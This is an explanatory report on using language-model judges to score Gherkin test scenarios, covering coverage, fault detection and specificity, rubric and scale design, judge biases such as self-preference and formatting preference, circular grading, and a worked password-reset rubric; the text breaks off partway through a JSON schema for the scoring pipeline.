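# Using a language model to score test scenarios: rubrics, temperature and the risk of circular grading

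## What is scored, and why a language model does the scoring

A test scenario describes a starting state, an action and an expected result, and teams use it to check that a system behaves as required. Language models now write scenarios faster than people can review them, and some teams also use language models to do the reviewing. This report calls the model that writes the scenarios the generator and the model that scores them the judge. The judge works from a rubric, which is the set of written criteria, scale and scoring rules in its instructions.

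### Scenarios and the people who write them

Many teams write scenarios in Gherkin, a grammar that gives plain text a fixed Given-When-Then structure. The scenario below adapts a cash-machine example from *PICKLES* (2026), a paper on writing requirements that testers can derive tests from.

```
Scenario: Withdrawing less than the balance
  Given a customer has 100 euros in the account
  When the customer withdraws 20 euros
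  Then the machine pays out 20 euros
  And the account holds 80 euros
```

"Given" introduces the starting state, "When" the action and "Then" the expected result. "And" continues whatever the line above it began.

Gherkin is used in behaviour-driven development, in which developers, testers and business staff discuss concrete examples of what the software should do, write them down as scenarios, and then automate them. *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei, 2026) illustrates the manual process with a quality-assurance lead who receives a request for time-limited access to shared files. She works out the cases (what happens at expiry, what happens when two permissions conflict), writes the scenario, and takes it through several rounds of review with developers and product owners, which takes hours for one feature.

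Language models can take over the drafting of test scenarios. Rathnayake and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini on 500 user stories (short statements of what a user wants and why) from four commercial products. In the industrial case described in *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 drafts scenarios from project tickets, and a later model-based check removes infeasible, redundant or irrelevant ones. Models have also written scenarios from text produced outside software teams, such as the food-safety regulations in *From Law to Gherkin* (2025).

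The system under test may itself be an AI application. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested in-car assistants, including one from BMW, on drivers' requests written by a model, such as one for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4. The expected result is a real venue that meets both conditions, and a language model judged whether the assistant's reply fitted the request. Grading the scenario, rather than the reply, means judging whether the request was worth making and whether the whole set of requests would catch an assistant that ignores ratings.

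### Measuring tests that run

Coverage is the share of the required behaviours that a set of scenarios exercises. Fault detection is the set's ability to fail when the system contains a fault. Specificity is how concretely a scenario states its inputs, steps and observable expected result. The cash-machine scenario is specific enough for a tester to carry out without asking questions. The scenario "a customer with enough money makes a withdrawal and the machine behaves correctly" is too vague for that, and two testers could disagree about whether it had passed.

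For coverage and fault detection there are established measurements, provided the tests run. A Gherkin scenario runs only once programmers have written step definitions, pieces of code that carry out each line on the real system. Tools such as Cucumber match the text to that code and report success or failure. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, use three standard ratios:

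- line coverage = lines executed ÷ executable lines
- branch coverage = decision outcomes exercised ÷ all decision outcomes
- mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants made

Suppose the cash machine's code has four executable lines. The first checks whether the amount exceeds the balance. If it doesn't, the next two lines subtract the amount and pay out the cash; otherwise, the last line refuses the request. The scenario above executes three of the four lines and one of the two decision outcomes, so line coverage is 75% and branch coverage is 50%. Adding a scenario in which the customer asks for 120 euros and the machine refuses raises both to 100%.

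Full coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests would detect a fault. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, gives the example of a division that fails only when the denominator is zero. A test that runs the line with any other denominator won't reveal the fault. Mutation testing checks whether the tests detect deliberate changes to the code. A tool creates altered copies of the code, called mutants, each with a small change. The tests kill a mutant when at least one of them fails on it.

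In the cash machine, one mutant might turn the minus sign into a plus. The account then ends at 120 euros instead of 80, so the original scenario fails, which kills the mutant. Another might change "no larger than" to "smaller than", so the machine refuses withdrawals of the entire balance. Both scenarios still pass, because neither tries exactly 100 euros. The mutation score is 50%, while line and branch coverage are both 100%. Deleting the expected results from the original scenario leaves coverage unchanged but lowers the mutation score to zero.

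Al-Ahmad and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they tested each of ten model configurations with four prompts on 100 Python classes. Coverage was near its maximum throughout and barely differed between configurations. The largest differences were in whether the generated tests ran at all, and the researchers excluded the suites that did not run instead of scoring them zero.

Researchers can also use real mistakes instead of planted ones. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, collected 200 incorrect submissions for each of 500 programming-contest problems and measured the share that at least one generated test exposed. Few ordinary projects have that many incorrect programs available.

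Even when tests can be run, coverage and mutation score only approximate what a team wants, which is tests that find real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined 101,123 generated tests in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* and found both measures informative for comparing models when the code given to the generator was correct. When that code might already contain the bug, coverage was no longer reliable. Mutation testing does not apply in that case, because it starts from tests that pass on the original code, and a test that exposes the bug fails on it.

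### Scenarios with no code to run

Reviewers often receive a plain-language scenario before anyone has written the step definitions, and sometimes before the feature exists, so code coverage and mutation testing can't yet measure it. Even once the scenario runs, code coverage doesn't reveal missing functionality. If the requirement sets a daily limit of 500 euros and the programmers forgot it, the two cash-machine scenarios still score 100%, because a coverage tool cannot count lines that nobody wrote. Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025) start from this gap in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*. They want to know whether the tests address the requirements, whereas coverage tools measure which code ran.

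A tester can count coverage of requirements without running anything. In equivalence partitioning, a method ISTQB teaches, the tester sorts inputs into groups that the system should treat alike, and coverage is the number of groups exercised divided by the number identified. For the cash machine, the groups might be amounts within the balance, amounts above it, and amounts that break the daily limit. The arithmetic is trivial, so the work is in reading the requirement, listing the groups and deciding which groups each scenario exercises.

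People do that work well but slowly. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model judges in software engineering, cites a survey in which 84% of researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it demands. An older automatic method measures how closely a text matches a reference text, but someone has to write a good reference first, and a correct answer in different words can score badly. A language-model judge needs neither running code nor a reference, and the most accurate one that Huang and colleagues tried cost about one dollar per thousand evaluations. The expert scores in the same study came from three senior engineers, each with at least eight years of API testing experience.

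### What a judge does

The judge receives the criteria and the scenario or set of scenarios to score, together with the requirement. It may also receive a reference answer. It returns a verdict, which can take several forms, usually with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improvement.

When the judge uses a scale, it scores each item separately, which He and colleagues call point-wise evaluation. Huang and colleagues had their judge read a requirement and its Gherkin script, then return a coverage percentage from 0 to 100 and a list of gaps.

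Pair-wise evaluation puts two items side by side and asks which is better. CodeJudgeBench, one of the benchmarks covered in *Bias in the Loop* (2026), works this way: it pairs a good answer with a bad one for code generation, code repair and unit test generation. A comparison spares the judge from deciding what a 7 out of 10 means, but the winner of a pair may still be a poor scenario. (Ranking a longer list extends the same idea.)

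The remaining format asks for a yes or no on each criterion, such as whether the scenario states the balance the customer should end up with, or whether any scenario in the set attempts a withdrawal above the daily limit. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces a prompt of this kind, which Lubos and colleagues used to have Llama 2 decide whether a software requirement had a given quality. According to the guidelines, the model agreed moderately with experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. In a summary of work by the same team with the same model, He and colleagues write that it identified most quality flaws. Both could be true if the model also objected to many requirements that the experts accepted, so a one-line summary of a judge's accuracy may be misleading.

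He and colleagues found 42 studies that used language models as judges in software engineering: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025, with the search ending in August of that year. The attention is very uneven. Generated code is the object in 27 of them and summaries of code in eight. Only three judge tests:

- Sollenberger and colleagues scored tests for compilers, and gave the judge the compiler's output and the results of running the tests.
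- Wang and colleagues built RUM, which covers test case documents, test scripts and reports. Fixed rules check syntax and naming, and the language model handles readability and coverage.
- CodeJudgeBench includes unit tests among its tasks.

RUM comes closest to scoring scenarios written in plain language. Two studies, by Huang and colleagues and by Rathnayake and colleagues, used language models to judge Gherkin scenarios themselves. Both appeared after the review's search, so its count of three is out of date. There are still few studies of this use, and much of what is known about language-model judges comes from their work on code and general chatbot answers.

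### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too heavy is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give the same result. But it is not valid, because that result is not the person's weight. Similarly, a language model judge may give a scenario 8 out of 10 for fault detection on every run, even if the scenario misses every fault in the system.

Huang and colleagues' results include a similar case. One of their weaker judges, the smaller GPT-OSS model at its low reasoning setting, missed the experts' coverage figure by about 17 points out of 100 on average. Over five runs, that average error had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Individual scores can vary even when the average is steady, so this does not prove that the judge is reliable on each item. Their paper uses "reliability" differently, to mean how often the judge returns output in the required format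 at the first attempt.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, some of which comes from the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next token. It doesn't reduce constant error, so the average of a hundred readings from the faulty scale is still 2 kg too high. He et al. point out that language models' errors tend to be consistent and reproducible, whereas the usual statistics for agreement between raters assume random human errors.

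A constant error is harmless for some purposes, such as ranking. A scale that is off by the same amount for everyone still ranks people correctly by weight, and a judge that scores every scenario too high by the same amount still picks out the best one. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error varies from one person or scenario to another.

### When the judge is related to the generator

Self-preference is an error of that kind, in which a judge scores its own output higher than output of equal quality from other sources. The same bias can extend to other models in the judge's family, meaning models from the same developer that share a lineage, training data or methods. The size of the effect depends on the models and the task, and measuring it requires an experiment designed for the purpose.

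Teams end up with a related generator and judge mostly through convenience. A team has a contract with one supplier and one API key in its pipeline, so it uses the strongest model it can afford both to write the scenarios and to judge them. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write all 100 of their scripts and then compared 20 judge configurations, all of them OpenAI models. They sort these into three "families" (GPT-4, GPT-5 and open-weight models), but in the broader sense used here, all 20 are related to the generator. The comparison with experts shows how far each judge was off, but not whether the judges were too generous, because the average error ignores direction. The study also can't show whether the relationship affected the scores, because it included no generator or judge from outside OpenAI.

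Sorokin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to write the drivers' requests and to judge the replies in their navigation tests. The conflict is milder there because the judge scored the assistant's replies, not the requests GPT-4o-mini had written. Rathnayake and colleagues show that this arrangement is avoidable. One of their judges was DeepSeek, while models from three other developers wrote the scenarios. DeepSeek's scores correlated strongly with those of human experts.

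Unlike self-preference, which is a property of the judge, circular grading is a fault in the set-up, where the judge, the rubric or the reference answers come from the same source as the work they grade. It can do damage even if the judge shows no self-preference. One exercise in ISTQB's *CT GenAI Syllabus v1.0* (2025) has trainees ask an AI for test cases based on a list of acceptance criteria, and then for a table showing that the test cases cover every criterion. If the model misread the daily limit as a limit per withdrawal when writing the scenarios, it may well misread it again when filling in the table, and the table will show the limit as covered.

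## Writing a rubric for coverage, fault detection and specificity

Take a website that lets users reset a forgotten password by email. Its requirement reads:

> A reset link works once, for 24 hours, and only for the account that requested it. A request for an unknown email address gets the same reply as a request for a known one.

The last rule stops strangers from finding out who has an account by typing in addresses. Suppose a generator returns three scenarios:

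```
Scenario 1: Using a new link
  Given Ana requested a reset link 1 hour ago
  When she opens the link and sets the password "Maple-42-river"
  Then she can log in with "Maple-42-river"
```

Scenario 2: Using a link twice
  Given Ana requested a reset link 1 hour ago
  And she has already set a new password with it
  When she opens the same link again
  Then the page shows "This link has already been used"
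  And the page has no password field

Scenario 3: Using an old link
  Given Ana requested a reset link 72 hours ago
  When she opens the link
  Then the page shows an error
```

### Counting obligations and faults

To score coverage, someone first splits the requirement into obligations, each a single behaviour that the system must show. Here there are five:

1. A valid link lets the user set a new password.
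2. The system refuses a link that the user has already used.
3. The system refuses a link more than 24 hours old.
4. The system refuses a link for any account except the one that requested it.
5. An unknown address gets the same reply as a known one.

The scenarios exercise the first three, so coverage is 3/5. None of them tries Ana's link on Ben's account or enters an unknown address.

Fault detection needs a different list, of mistakes that a programmer could plausibly make:

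- A: The link still works after its first use.
- B: The system never checks the link's age.
- C: The system accepts links for 48 hours instead of 24.
- D: The system never checks which account the link belongs to.

For each fault, the judge works out what a system with that fault would do in each scenario, and whether any scenario would fail. Scenario 2 fails under fault A, because the page offers the password field again. Scenario 3 fails under fault B, because a three-day-old link opens normally. But scenario 3 passes under fault C, because 72 hours is more than 48 and the faulty system refuses the link as a correct one would. No scenario involves a second account, so fault D also goes unnoticed, and the fault detection score is 2/4.

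Coverage and fault detection can change independently. Changing 72 hours to 25 in scenario 3 catches fault C and raises fault detection to 3/4, while coverage stays at 3/5. Adding a scenario for an unknown address instead raises coverage to 4/5 but leaves fault detection at 2/4, because no listed fault concerns that reply, though a fuller list would include one. With a single score for "thoroughness", the team couldn't tell which of these changes the set needs.

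A fault-detection score of this kind is a prediction about tests that nobody has run, and it covers only the faults on the list. For example, if a programmer set the limit to 12 hours, all three scenarios would still pass, and so would the 25-hour version of scenario 3. A scenario that checks whether a 23-hour-old link still works would catch that mistake.

### What makes a result checkable

Scenario 3 expects an error. The message "This link has expired" would satisfy it, but so would "Internal server error" from a page that had crashed. A checkable version ends like this:

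```
  Then the page shows "This link has expired"
  And the page has no password field
```

Specificity is a property of a single scenario, while coverage and fault detection are properties of the whole set. Scenario 3 should therefore keep its credit for obligation 3 even though its ending is vague. Otherwise the vague ending would lower two scores, and the team couldn't tell a missing test from a badly worded one.

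### Who writes the lists

The obligations should come from people who can settle what the requirement means, usually a product owner and a tester working together. Developers and support staff are better placed to write the fault list, because they know what has broken before. The generator should write neither, because that would make the grading circular, as a later section explains.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has useful rules for such items. Each item should be clear about what meets it, test exactly one thing, be measurable, and not depend on another item's score. Requirement lists most easily break the rule about testing one thing. If the writer merges obligations 2, 3 and 4 into "the system refuses invalid links", the list shrinks to three obligations, and a judge will probably accept the used-link scenario as covering the merged one.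 Coverage then rises from 60% to 67%, and the report no longer shows that a test for Ben's account is missing.

The same thing happens with faults. If "the expiry is wrong" replaces faults B and C, the 72-hour scenario catches one reading of it and misses the other. A lenient judge answers yes, so fault detection rises from 50% to 67%, and the score no longer shows that a 48-hour limit would go undetected. Obligations like "the link is secure" are worse, since almost any scenario with a link could count as covering them.

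Grouping the items under headings may help a writer notice gaps. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared rubric criteria proposed by models with criteria written by experts. Models that arranged their criteria in a tree, with broad dimensions above specific checks, produced more of the experts' criteria than models that wrote a flat list. For the reset link, the headings could be use, age, account and reply.

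### Yes/no items or a scale

Both lists lead to yes/no questions. A reviewer can check each answer against the scenarios, and ordinary code can calculate the percentages, so the judge doesn't have to estimate them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) points out that yes/no items also avoid the calibration problems of numerical scores, but reports that judges still favoured their own output when using them.

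Some evidence favours a middle option. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges that score AI agents' use of software tools as 0, 0.5 or 1. Converting these scores to yes or no produced a ranking of the judges that was almost unrelated to the original (a rank correlation of 0.03), and the paper recommends keeping three levels. But the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, so the judges that gave 0.5 most often gained the most. The result is a good reason to keep middle verdicts once they are collected, but it doesn't show that judges do worse when the prompt offers only yes and no.

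"Unclear" is a useful third answer in the reset rubric. If a scenario begins "Given Ana has an old link", it doesn't establish whether the link is more than 24 hours old. Counting "unclear" as "no" keeps the score strict, and reporting it separately shows that the scenario may need only a specific age for the link.

Specificity comes in degrees, so a scale suits it better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three scales by having 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on each. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one rater is consistently harsher, even when both rank the items alike. The correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

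Those gaps are small compared with the differences between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same and 0.517 for open-ended chatbot answers, where the 0–10 scale did best. Each task had 25 items, so the best scale for any one task is uncertain. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, so the study compared the scales' ranges rather than how many levels they had.

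### What the range alone does to scores

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, isolated the effect of the range. GPT-5-mini answered questions from six benchmarks and then graded its own answers under 13 different ranges, from the ordinary 0–5 and 0–100 to oddities such as 0.74–1.48. The answers and the rest of the prompt stayed fixed. The researchers converted every score to a common 0–100 scale:

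converted score = (score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) × 100

Changing the range altered the converted scores by more than rounding can explain. Compared with the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of them moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Scores shifted even between ordinary ranges. On an instruction-following benchmark, a fifth moved by more than 10 points when the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–10.

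The most unstable ranges, which the researchers tested separately, suggest why. The judge tended to pick familiar-looking numbers near the top, whether or not they were the maximum:

| Range in the prompt | Commonest score | Share of all scores | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, a score of 7.0 is only four-fifths of the way up, although it looks nearly perfect. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one helped more on mathematics problems than on open-ended chat questions. For this scale, the share of scores more than 10 points away from the 0–5 result fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on the mathematics problems and from 97.1% to 71.6% on the chat questions.

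Kim and colleagues also had the judge score answers from eight models. On the two benchmarks where they compared rankings, the models ranked in the same order under every range they tried. The choice of range therefore matters less for teams that only want to know which generator is better than for teams with a pass mark. In the main runs, they gave the judge no description of the intermediate scores, so a scale with described levels may give steadier scores.

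The table also shows that almost four in five scores on the 0–5 scale were the maximum. Many of the answers were correct and deserved full marks, but a scale on which most scenarios get the top score can't separate good ones from adequate ones, so the descriptions of the levels have to make that distinction clear.

### Describing each level

These descriptions are called anchors. Neither scale study tried 1 to 5, but five levels are few enough to describe individually. "Poor, fair, good, very good, excellent" would be little help, because the judge would still have to decide what counts as good. For specificity, the anchors can count the parts of a scenario that leave room for disagreement:

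- 5: The scenario states every value it needs, and its expected result is something a tester can observe.
- 4: A value is missing, but any reasonable choice gives the same verdict.
- 3: One part (starting state, action or expected result) is so vague that two testers could reach different verdicts.
- 2: Two parts are that vague.
- 1: All three parts are that vague, or there is no expected result.

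Scenario 1 gets a 5. Scenario 2 gets a 4 because it leaves out the password Ana chose the first time, which can't affect the outcome. Scenario 3 gets a 3 because it doesn't specify the error.

Concrete wording measurably improves a judge's accuracy. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave judges 1,753 questions with four answers each and counted how often the best answer got the highest score. The standard prompt listed general qualities such as helpfulness and depth. Adding one sentence on what to check for each type of task, such as valid steps and a correct answer in mathematics, raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no cost. The gain came largely from mathematics, where accuracy rose 12 points, and from harmful requests that a good answer refuses, where it rose about three points. The other types of question showed no clear change.

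They also tried showing the judge an already scored example. This added one to two points, with a bad example helping slightly more than a good one, but the benefit vanished when they averaged eight scores per answer. A short example under each anchor is therefore worth including, though the gain is likely to be small. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) follows this design, giving GPT-4o definitions and examples for six criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The examples in the reset rubric are about a cash machine so that the judge can't score a scenario just by matching its text to an example.

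Anchors don't make different judges equally strict. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on the exam's official five-part rubric, which has a maximum of 1,000 points. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below. All 12 correlated with the human scores about equally well, so a correlation would not have revealed these differences in strictness. A scenario that one model scores 4 for specificity may get a 3 from another, so a team that changes its judge can't compare the new scores directly with the old.

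### One criterion at a time

Human examiners who like an essay's style tend to give its argument a higher mark too, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. A judge could make the same mistake with scenario 3. If someone made its ending precise, the scenario would look more professional, and the judge might credit it with catching the 48-hour fault even though it would still miss it.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's five sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. When six of the cheaper judges gave each sub-score in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. Sunkavalli added this test after the planned part of the study. It is unclear whether the judges show more halo than trained people, because the first comparison reversed when Sunkavalli repeated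 it with people and models scoring the same essays on the same traits.

Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three inexpensive judges on nine human-labelled collections of texts, once with the whole rubric in a single call and once with a separate call for each criterion. Accuracy clearly differed in only four of the 27 comparisons. The single call was better in two, both on essays by language learners, and worse in the other two. Switching methods changed 12% to 24% of individual verdicts, but repeating the single call also changed 7% to 14%.

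These findings may be compatible. Accuracy here means agreement with human labels, so if the human labelers were subject to halo, a judge that shares it loses no accuracy. A team that wants to know whether its scenarios are vague or incomplete still needs the scores to be separate.

Separate calls for every item cost Rao and Callison-Burch about 1.8 times as much with two of the judges. A reasonable compromise for test scenarios is one call for all five coverage obligations, one for all four faults, and one per scenario for specificity. This separates the criteria most likely to influence each other without sending the judge the same three scenarios nine times.

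If a team splits the lists further, each item should keep its heading. In another experiment, *From Structure to Validity* took answers that met every criterion and altered them to break particular ones. In all six settings tested, judges detected the violations better when they saw a criterion with the broader dimension above it than when they saw it alone. A judge could mistake "The link still works after its first use" for a requirement unless it also sees that the item is a fault.

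### Reasons before scores

A language model writes its answer from left to right, so a reason that comes after the score can't affect the score. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether putting the analysis first helps, as part of a comparison of nine strategies for reducing bias. Five models compared pairs of chatbot answers. The table shows how often they agreed with people on 400 pairs.

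| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Analysis first | Both, in two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The rubric alone produced no statistically significant gain for any model. Its five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) were general, much like the qualities in Lail and Markham's standard prompt, so this result is weak evidence against a rubric with specific items. Requiring analysis first clearly helped only Claude Sonnet 4, which also improved from 74% to 87% on a harder set of pairs where the worse answer was superficially attractive. The results in the last column can't be credited to the prompt alone, because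 that strategy also ran each comparison a second time with the answers swapped and called a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

These are older models, and many current ones reason before answering regardless of what the prompt asks for. Putting the reason first still has a practical benefit, because the rubric can dictate what the reason must contain. For fault C, the judge should write that a system with a 48-hour limit refuses a 72-hour-old link, that scenario 3 expects an error, and that the scenario therefore passes. A reviewer can check each of those steps, but not a general claim such as "The scenarios test expiry thoroughly".

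### Length and formatting

Soumik also measured how much an answer's appearance sways a judge. In one set of pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and the other plain prose, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picks markdown. The score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

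Every judge except GPT-4o chose Markdown in 73% to 97% of cases, whereas two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred it 57% of the time on average. Two people are a small sample, but the gap is wide enough that readability alone seems unlikely to explain the judges' preference.

Length had a less uniform effect. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the padded versions, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short versions at −0.12. When the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of a complete one, all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so even the models that favoured padding could recognise missing content.

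Writing the analysis before the verdict reduced the preference for markdown in some models (from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4), but no strategy reduced the length bias in all of them. Soumik recommends either converting answers to the same format before judging or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Test scenarios are easy to convert because a script can strip out bold type and bullet points and leave plain Gherkin. For the second option, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes a warning in the prompt that names the bias. The reset rubric includes one because it adds only a sentence to the prompt.

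Yes/no lists should give some protection against padding. Ten versions of the used-link scenario still cover one obligation, so they score no higher than one. But Soumik tested only pairwise choices, so the bias scores can't be applied to yes/no items.

### Weights and totals

Managers often want a single score, and the reset example shows how much that score depends on the weights. Below are the original set and the two repairs, each with two averages of coverage and fault detection, one weighting them equally and the other counting coverage double.

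| Set | Coverage | Fault detection | Equal weights | Coverage double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/5 | 2/4 | 55% | 57% |
| Scenario 3 uses a 25-hour-old link | 3/5 | 3/4 | 67.5% | 65% |
| Extra scenario for an unknown address | 4/5 | 2/4 | 65% | 70% |

Which repair is better depends on the weights, and the scenarios give no basis for choosing them. Even when everyone accepts the weights, the total doesn't show the reasons for the score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, makes this objection to single overall scores. A total of 65% could result from an untested obligation or a badly chosen number of hours, and the team would have to check the separate scores to find out which.

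Some teams do need weights. Huang and colleagues, for example, used a weighted rubric with four parts, which the next section describes. The people who own the requirement should set the weights, which can stay out of the judge's prompt. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Pombal and colleagues used, gives each yes/no item a weight that the judge never sees. Code applies the weights afterwards, so changing them doesn't require new verdicts.

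A minimum works better than a weight for obligations that nobody would trade away. A perfect specificity score doesn't make up for a bug that lets anyone reset Ben's password with Ana's link. The team can reject any set that leaves obligation 4 uncovered. Otherwise, it can report the original set's scores as they are: coverage 3/5, fault detection 2/4, and specificity 5, 4 and 3.

### The full rubric

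The judge receives the shared instructions with each part, followed by the scenarios. The scoring rules at the end are for the team's code.

```
SHARED INSTRUCTIONS

You are reviewing test scenarios for this requirement:

A reset link works once, for 24 hours, and only for the account
  that requested it. A request for an unknown email address gets
  the same reply as a request for a known one.

The judge model should assess only what the scenarios state, without filling in missing steps or values. It should ignore length, formatting and polish, because judges often overrate text that is long or neatly laid out. It should write its reason before each verdict.

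PART 1: COVERAGE (one call for the whole set)

For each obligation, decide whether at least one scenario creates
the situation and expects the required outcome. Accept a loosely
worded outcome here.

O1  A valid link lets the user set a new password.
  O2  The system refuses a link that the user has already used.
  O3  The system refuses a link more than 24 hours old.
  O4  The system refuses a link for any account except the one
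      that requested it.
  O5  An unknown address gets the same reply as a known one.

For each obligation, the model quotes the relevant lines and names the scenario they come from, then answers YES, NO or UNCLEAR. It answers UNCLEAR only when the answer depends on a value that the scenario leaves out.

PART 2: FAULT DETECTION (one call for the whole set)

Each item below is a fault, not a requirement. For each one, assume the
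system has that fault and is otherwise correct. Decide whether at least
one scenario would fail.

FA  The link still works after its first use.
  FB  The system never checks the link's age.
  FC  The system accepts links for 48 hours instead of 24.
  FD  The system never checks which account the link belongs to.

For each fault, the grader picks the scenario most likely to fail. It states what the faulty system would do in that scenario, using the scenario's own values, and compares this with the expected result. It then answers YES, NO or UNCLEAR, as in Part 1. A scenario on the same topic as the fault does not count unless it would fail.

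PART 3: SPECIFICITY (one call for each scenario)

Consider the starting state, the action and the expected result.
A part is vague if two careful testers could read it differently
and reach different verdicts. Name any vague part, then give one
whole number from 1 to 5.

A scenario scores 5 for specificity if it states every value it needs and a tester can observe the expected result, as in "An account holds 100 euros. The customer withdraws 20 euros. The machine pays out 20 euros." It scores 4 if a value is missing but any reasonable choice gives the same verdict, as in "An account holds 100 euros. The customer withdraws part of it. The machine pays out the amount requested." It scores 3 if one of its three parts (the starting state, the action or the expected result) is vague, as in "An account holds 100 euros. The customer withdraws 120 euros. The machine responds correctly." It scores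 2 if two parts are vague, as in "An account holds some money. The customer withdraws 120 euros. The machine responds correctly." It scores 1 if all three parts are vague or there is no expected result, as in "Withdrawals work."

SCORING RULES (for the team's code, not for the judge)

  Coverage         = number of YES answers in Part 1, out of 5
  Fault detection  = number of YES answers in Part 2, out of 4
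  Specificity      = the score of each scenario, listed separately

  Count UNCLEAR as NO, and list every UNCLEAR item for a person
  to read. Reject the set if O4 is not YES. Do not add the three
  scores together.
```

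## Assembling the scoring pipeline

A rubric becomes a working grader once code sends it to a model, checks the reply and turns the verdicts into scores. For the password-reset rubric, that code does the following:

1. Load the requirement, the scenarios and the rubric.
2. Remove anything that shows who wrote the scenarios.
3. Fill in the prompt and call the judge.
4. Check that the reply has the right format.
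5. Repeat the call if it failed.
6. Combine the verdicts into scores.
7. Save the model version, the prompt and the raw reply.

### Checks before the judge

A judge call costs money and can give a different answer when repeated, so ordinary code should do every check that doesn't need judgement. Cucumber's Gherkin parser, available for languages such as JavaScript and Go, reports syntax errors. It accepts a scenario with no "Then" line, so a few extra lines of code should check for missing parts. Code can also find exact duplicates by comparing scenarios after removing extra spaces. It can't reliably tell that "Ana opens the link again" and "Ana reuses the link" describe the same test, so the judge or a person has to find near-duplicates.

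Next, the code removes author labels, because a label can change the score even when it is false. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of 20 story ingredients. Models had picked these sets from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the wording could not reveal which model had picked a set. The researchers then labelled each set as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". On a scale from 1 to 7, sets labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and sets labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of which model had picked them. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own.

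File names can have a similar effect. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small but detectable bias. Judges preferred texts whose file names pointed to a human author over texts whose names pointed to a model, and often scored texts with uninformative names lowest. The paper recommends scrambling such metadata before judging. For example, `gpt41_reset_v2.feature` becomes "Scenario 1", and the code keeps a private list linking the numbers to the files. The code also has to remove comments and tags that name a model. Every scenario then has the same kind of neutral name, though its writing style may still point to its author.

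The code then copies the requirement, the scenarios and one part of the rubric into a prompt template. It should stop if any slot is empty, because a judge may return plausible scores for a requirement it never received.

### The format of the reply

Programs can't easily pick a verdict out of a paragraph, so most pipelines ask for JSON, a text format made of named fields. A schema lists the fields and the values each may take. Here is one for a single item in the fault-detection part:

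```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "id":       {"enum": ["FA", "FB", "FC", "FD"]},
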